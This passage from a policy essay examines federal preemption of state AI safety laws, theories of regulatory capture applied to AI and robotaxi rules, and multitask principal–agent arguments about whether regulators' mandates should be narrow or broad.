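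To set a federal disclosure standard for AI models, the FCC would first have to show that the Communications Act lets it regulate how AI developers report risks. The Act covers communication by wire and radio. People use the internet to reach chatbots, but they also use it to reach banks and newspapers, and the FCC is not generally thought to have authority over what those businesses disclose. The agency could instead rely on its power to preempt state requirements that effectively prohibit telecommunications services. That power might apply to a state law that kept a phone company from using AI to run its network, but it would be very hard to apply to SB 53, which requires AI developers to publish documents.

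The same principle affects agencies that say another body is responsible for a harm. If the FAA is right that it has no power over drone privacy, it would struggle to argue that its rules preempt a state's limits on drone filming. A narrow federal mandate therefore often leaves states free to regulate, unless Congress itself has preempted state law.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft and its successors

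Congress can limit state AI laws, which the FCC probably cannot do. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combined federal rules for frontier models with a limit on state laws. The limit would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the limit focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

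In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, as they already do in California. The draft also included a voluntary federal program for testing models and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

A ban on state laws about AI "development" could affect laws about how chatbots behave, because developers create many of a chatbot's habits in training. A state law requiring companion chatbots to show a crisis hotline number would probably survive, since it concerns the finished product. But if a state required developers to train their models not to encourage delusions, a company could argue that the state was regulating development. If the federal rules dealt only with catastrophic risk, the draft could have blocked such a law without replacing it.

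In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its "sweeping preemption".

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

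By December, this had changed. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not preempt stronger state laws, and neither do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan may have lost her main Republican ally, Obernolte, as a result. He has not formally joined the revised bill, though she says they are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Maloy has praised it for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

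Even if Congress eventually passes one of these bills, it will have acted slowly compared with how quickly the failures occurred. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on July 16, 2026. More than four months later, Congress had produced several proposals to address the dangers of frontier models but no binding rule. Like the robotaxi bills, the three proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first or their sponsors reintroduce them.

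### The case for one national rule and the states' reply

A developer normally trains a model once and releases it in every state at once. If one state requires a change in training, users in the other 49 get the changed model too, although they had no vote on it. A pandemic or a large cyberattack would also cross state borders, and the federal government has the classified information about weapons that an evaluator would need. Obernolte and Trahan argued in a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a clear national framework could both protect Americans and support innovation.

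These are strong reasons to have a federal rule on catastrophic risk, but weaker reasons to remove state laws before a good federal rule exists. The expertise argument is especially hard for a state to answer. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", in a Roll Call story that ArcaMax republished. He pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection that did far more for people than the June draft would have.

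The patchwork of state laws is also less of a burden here than it sounds. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, so a company can use much of the same work for both. The main duties fall on very large developers, which can manage to file a report within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in the other. California's SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. But state laws may not stay so similar. If New York brought back its ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk, a developer might have to choose between withdrawing its model from New York and changing it for everyone.

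States have also tried out rules that Congress can borrow. The July FRONTIER text took most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, so Congress would have had less to work with if the 2025 moratorium had passed. But the states do not reject uniformity in principle. SB 53 preempts new city and county laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, for much the same reason that Obernolte wanted federal law to override SB 53.

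California's clause is a better model for Congress than the June draft because it overrides local law only on the subject that the state law regulates. A federal equivalent would give developers a single set of rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and let states regulate chatbots that harm their users. Different state rules are easier to justify for those chatbots, since a company can change a crisis message or an age check for one state without retraining its model.

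Andrew Freedman supported the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases, warning against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". Freedman runs Fathom, a group that supports independent assessors for AI. The bill would let assessors update their methods as the technology changes, but neither they nor the Under Secretary could update its definition of catastrophic risk, so his warning also applies to that definition.

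## Who writes the limits, and the case for narrow mandates

Companies have good reason to care how a legislature defines the harms a regulator may consider, and Anthropic proposed its own definition in its draft bill on frontier AI. It is much harder to show that an industry got a limit written into law, or that the limit harmed the public. Legislators can also have legitimate reasons to keep the list of harms short, whether or not a company has asked them to.

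### Why industries seek regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. A rule that keeps new companies out is worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because new companies would arrive to share the subsidy. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since 1938.

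Voters tolerate this because each of them loses too little to follow the issue. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, or roughly $25 per person, while the refiners who gained had strong reason to fund campaigns. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten well-funded opponents and gets little thanks from everyone else.

In one test of the theory, Stigler used rules that look like ordinary protection of the roads. By the early 1930s, every state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railroads mainly on short trips. Stigler found stricter limits where the railroads' average haul was short, and looser ones where many farmers had trucks or the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored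 railroads more openly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Writers now use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry's own actions steer regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

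Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) formalized Stigler's argument and reached a less bleak conclusion. In the model, every gain for an industry provokes opposition, and quieting it takes resources, so even the winning group gets less than it wants. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 fits this fairly well, since the final version left towns more power over cell towers than an early draft would have.

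### Why a limit can outlast influence over officials

A company that wins over an official may lose the benefit when the official retires or the governor changes, but a limit in a statute stays until a legislature removes it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, builds on their 1987 article and explains why removing such a limit is difficult.

An agency can depart from the deal its legislators made. Suppose the House wants to allow 100 robotaxis in a city, the Senate 300 and the President 500, and they settle on 300. The agency then allows 400. The House and Senate pass a bill to restore the limit of 300, but the President prefers 400 and vetoes it. Unless Congress can override the veto, the agency can choose any number from 100 to 500, because at least one of the three would oppose reversing its choice.

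Legislators who foresee this problem try to bind the agency in advance. If they know what they want, they can write it into the statute, for example as a closed list of permit criteria. McCubbins and colleagues call this legislative specificity. If legislators are less sure, they can design procedures that "stack the deck" for the groups they favor. American law makes a company prove that a drug is safe before selling it. McCubbins and colleagues contrast this with chemicals, where someone had to prove the danger before the government could keep a product off the market. When the evidence is uncertain, the drug rule favors patients and the chemicals rule favors chemical companies. The procedures can also work on "autopilot", so that if the favored groups change their minds, the agency's decisions change with them and Congress doesn't have to pass a new law.

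The vetoes that protect a wayward agency also protect a narrow permit law. A consumer group that wants to widen the law must persuade the House, the Senate and the President, while a company that likes the law needs only one of them to refuse. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) makes the related point that once an industry has shaped a statute in its favor, other groups will find it very hard to turn the agency back toward the public interest.

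The bar on considering tower emissions has lasted thirty years, through many changes in the FCC's membership. Some limits end sooner, though. Congress undid the limit on drone registration soon after a court enforced it, and Texas rewrote much of its 2017 robotaxi law after eight years but kept the ban on city rules.

The evidence that procedures bind agencies is mixed. Critics point out that the coalition behind a procedure eventually leaves office, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, which studied a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors, found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This counts against the idea that legislators can use public comment procedures to favor the groups they want to help. The finding is less relevant to an express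 bar or a closed list of permit criteria, which restricts the agency no matter who comments.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture too easily. Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it, but almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. They would require a claim of capture to show:

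- an idea of the public interest that is defeasible, meaning that evidence or argument could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive does not satisfy the last requirement. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, so it makes more sense to reduce the industry's influence than to abolish the agency. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against competitors. Their examples include preempting state law and using jurisdictional boundaries to keep an aggressive agency away, so a limit on permit criteria could qualify.

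The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding and notes that even the airline case, which Carpenter and Moss consider the closest to meeting it, lacks full proof. The public interest is the hardest part to identify. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one could look for it in the statutes Congress has passed. That works when an agency may have strayed from its statute, as California's utilities commission arguably did by concentrating on passengers, but not when industry may have shaped the statute itself, because any provision it obtained would count as the public interest.

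The wireless industry clearly tried to limit towns' powers before Congress barred them in 1996 from considering tower emissions. In December 1994, the industry's trade association, CTIA, petitioned the FCC to preempt state and local regulation of tower sites. Congress gave the industry less than it asked for, and the committee that settled the 1996 Act's final text told the FCC to end its proceeding on the subject. The petition does not show who asked for the bar on considering emissions, or whether legislators would have written it anyway.

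It is also doubtful that the bar moved policy away from the public interest. One reasonable view of that interest is good phone coverage, with safety limits that a competent body keeps up to date, and town boards were not competent to do this. The lack of a deadline for the FCC to review its limits is harder to defend, but legislators could have left one out through carelessness. The evidence supports weak capture at most and does not prove it.

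The shift toward the industry is clearer in the 2017 Texas ban on city rules. Cities lost the power to set conditions on robotaxis, and no state agency gained a similar power until 2026. If the public interest is safe streets under rules that work across a large state, the ban served the need for statewide rules but neglected safety.

Companies that planned to run driverless cars had an obvious motive to want the ban. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for evidence that particular companies sought it and that their efforts made a difference. A list of companies that spoke in favor of the bill would show only that they supported it. Many legislators may also have supported the ban because they disliked local regulation of transport. The same legislature overrode city rules on ride-hailing companies such as Uber in 2017, though those companies had lobbied hard against the rules. The case for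 capture in Texas therefore rests on benefit and motive, which are not enough to pass the test.

Industry influence is an even weaker explanation for California's passenger safety test, because San Francisco's agencies proposed much of it. Anthropic's draft meets the requirement of industry action better than either statute, since the company pitched the text to lawmakers. But Congress has not adopted the draft, so policy has not shifted.

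### Opinion and evidence on capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The participants included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI models. The channels of influence that came up most often were:

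| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical or social prestige | 7 |
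| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |

Agenda-setting matters most for permit criteria, because legislators are unlikely to list a harm that nobody has raised with them. One participant, an AI ethics researcher, said that companies draw attention to text and image generation and away from uses such as surveillance. Another described attempts to narrow the European Union's AI Act by raising the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced.

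Most participants did not think American AI policy was already captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. None suggested that companies were then trying to capture regulation by changing its institutional structure. But the interviews took place almost two years before the executive order against state AI laws, and before the federal bills that would have overridden those laws.

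These are informed opinions from a small group. The researchers showed participants a table of possible channels before asking which were relevant, which probably raised some of the counts. The count of 15 is the number of interviews that treated agenda-setting as important, and it doesn't measure how often agenda-setting changed a law.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns included narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. But a company can argue that regulation stifles innovation without changing anyone's mind, and sometimes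 the argument is correct, so a case that fits one of the patterns does not necessarily pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the theory that companies gain control of regulators by supplying most of the technical information. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses introduced less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone give companies this control. This is somewhat reassuring about the public part of the process, but it does not cover private meetings or the legislature's earlier decision about what the agency may weigh.

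### The case for keeping mandates narrow

A narrow mandate makes it easier to hold an agency responsible. If legislators tell an agency to reduce crashes and crashes rise, everyone can see that something has gone wrong. An agency with a duty to promote safety, mobility, employment and pleasant neighborhoods can excuse a failure on one by pointing to another. It can also justify almost any decision on a permit, so a company cannot tell in advance what it has to prove. Choosing between taxi drivers' income and blind passengers' freedom is also a political decision, and elected legislators have a better claim to make it than an agency's staff.

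Broad criteria give more groups a way to use the permit process for their own ends. In Stigler's example, railroads benefited from truck weight limits that a state could defend as protection for its highways. He also noted that building unions had used building codes to keep out labor-saving materials. Taxi companies could similarly use a rule that lets a regulator refuse robotaxis over "community impact", and neighbors who dislike the look of a cell tower could cite its emissions. Carpenter and Moss focus on industry but agree that labor unions and activists can also capture regulation.

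*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* applies this argument to a central AI regulator. AI threatens the economic interests of groups such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, any of which might try to influence the regulator. Technology companies, by contrast, have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Few of Wei's participants raised that danger, which is consistent with this view.

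Campaigners with good motives can make the problem worse. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls them "Baptists", after the story that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, for opposite reasons. By focusing policymakers on harms, these groups give industry lobbyists openings to shape the resulting rules in their favor. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will seek advice from the large companies that understand it.

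Even a rule that protects the public can favor big companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later examples: large drug companies can afford FDA-required testing much more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks left the market after the 2010 financial reforms. Likewise, an AI law that requires companies to document twenty kinds of harm could be unaffordable for a new competitor but only a nuisance for a company as large as OpenAI.

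These are good reasons to be careful about what goes on the list, but they don't justify every omission. A legislature can exclude lost taxi fares and still let the regulator consider blocked ambulances. The two are easy to tell apart because a late ambulance harms a patient, while a lost fare usually just means a customer preferred another service. A precise criterion such as "delay to emergency vehicles" also gives a taxi company much less room to argue against a permit than a phrase like "community impact".

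The accountability argument also depends on some agency being responsible for each important harm. In California, no agency was accountable for the stalled cars when it decided whether to grant a permit.

### Crashes, blocked streets and effort

Another argument for narrow mandates does not depend on anyone's bad motives. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest, and the same can happen to a regulator.

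Suppose a robotaxi agency has ten inspectors. The first inspector on crashes prevents 10 units of harm a year, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, because the agency tackles the easiest problems first. On blocked streets, the first inspector prevents 8 units, the second 7, and so on down to zero. The best division is six inspectors on crashes and four on streets, which prevents 45 + 26 = 71 units.

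Now suppose that legislators can count crashes but have no figures on blocked streets, and that they set the agency's budget by its results on crashes. The agency then puts all ten inspectors on crashes. The harm it prevents from crashes rises from 45 units to 55, so legislators see an improvement, but the total harm it prevents falls from 71 to 55.

| Arrangement | Inspectors on crashes | Inspectors on streets | Total harm prevented |
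|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, with a budget that depends on crashes | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| One agency, with a fixed budget and a fifth of its effort wasted | 5 | 3 | 61 |
| Two agencies, one for each harm | 6 | 4 | 71 |
| An agency for crashes and none for streets | 10 | 0 | 55 |

Holmström and Milgrom showed that a weak reward can therefore work better than a strong one. Inspectors on a fixed budget may not try as hard, but even if they waste a fifth of their effort, they do more good by dividing the rest sensibly than by putting all their effort into crashes. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, so that the two tasks don't compete for the same person's effort. This is the best theoretical case for narrow mandates. In the example, two agencies prevent the most harm, provided the one responsible for streets works hard even though there are no figures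 to judge it by.

The last row describes a weakness in many real arrangements. A legislature that creates an agency to handle crashes but assigns no one to handle blocked streets gets the same result as one that gives a single agency both jobs and judges it only on crashes. The example also counts against simply broadening the mandate. If California told its Department of Motor Vehicles to consider blocked streets but still judged it on crashes, the department would have little reason to change how it used its staff.

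Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied similar reasoning to agencies with several goals, arguing that they tend to neglect secondary goals that conflict with their main one, especially when the secondary goals are hard to measure. Public land agencies are a natural example, since an official can count the timber sold from a forest much more easily than measure the value of its wildlife.

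Dividing the goals between agencies does not remove the conflict, because somebody still has to decide how much timber to give up to protect wildlife. One remedy is to let a second agency formally comment on the first one's decisions or block them. States could block a reactor's license under the water pollution law of 1970, while San Francisco could only comment on robotaxi permits.

The argument for narrow mandates fails if no second agency exists, or if preemption stops the second agency from acting. It is also weak when one design decision affects both harms, as it did with Waymo's cars and the school buses in Austin. Two agencies, each responsible for one harm, could keep asking for opposite changes to the same software, so someone has to consider both harms.

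Finally, blocked streets could become easier to measure. A robotaxi records its location and how long it has been stopped, so a company can count its stops far more easily than a city can by collecting emergency calls. Legislators who required those counts could judge an agency on both crashes and stops, and would have less reason to keep blocked streets out of its mandate.
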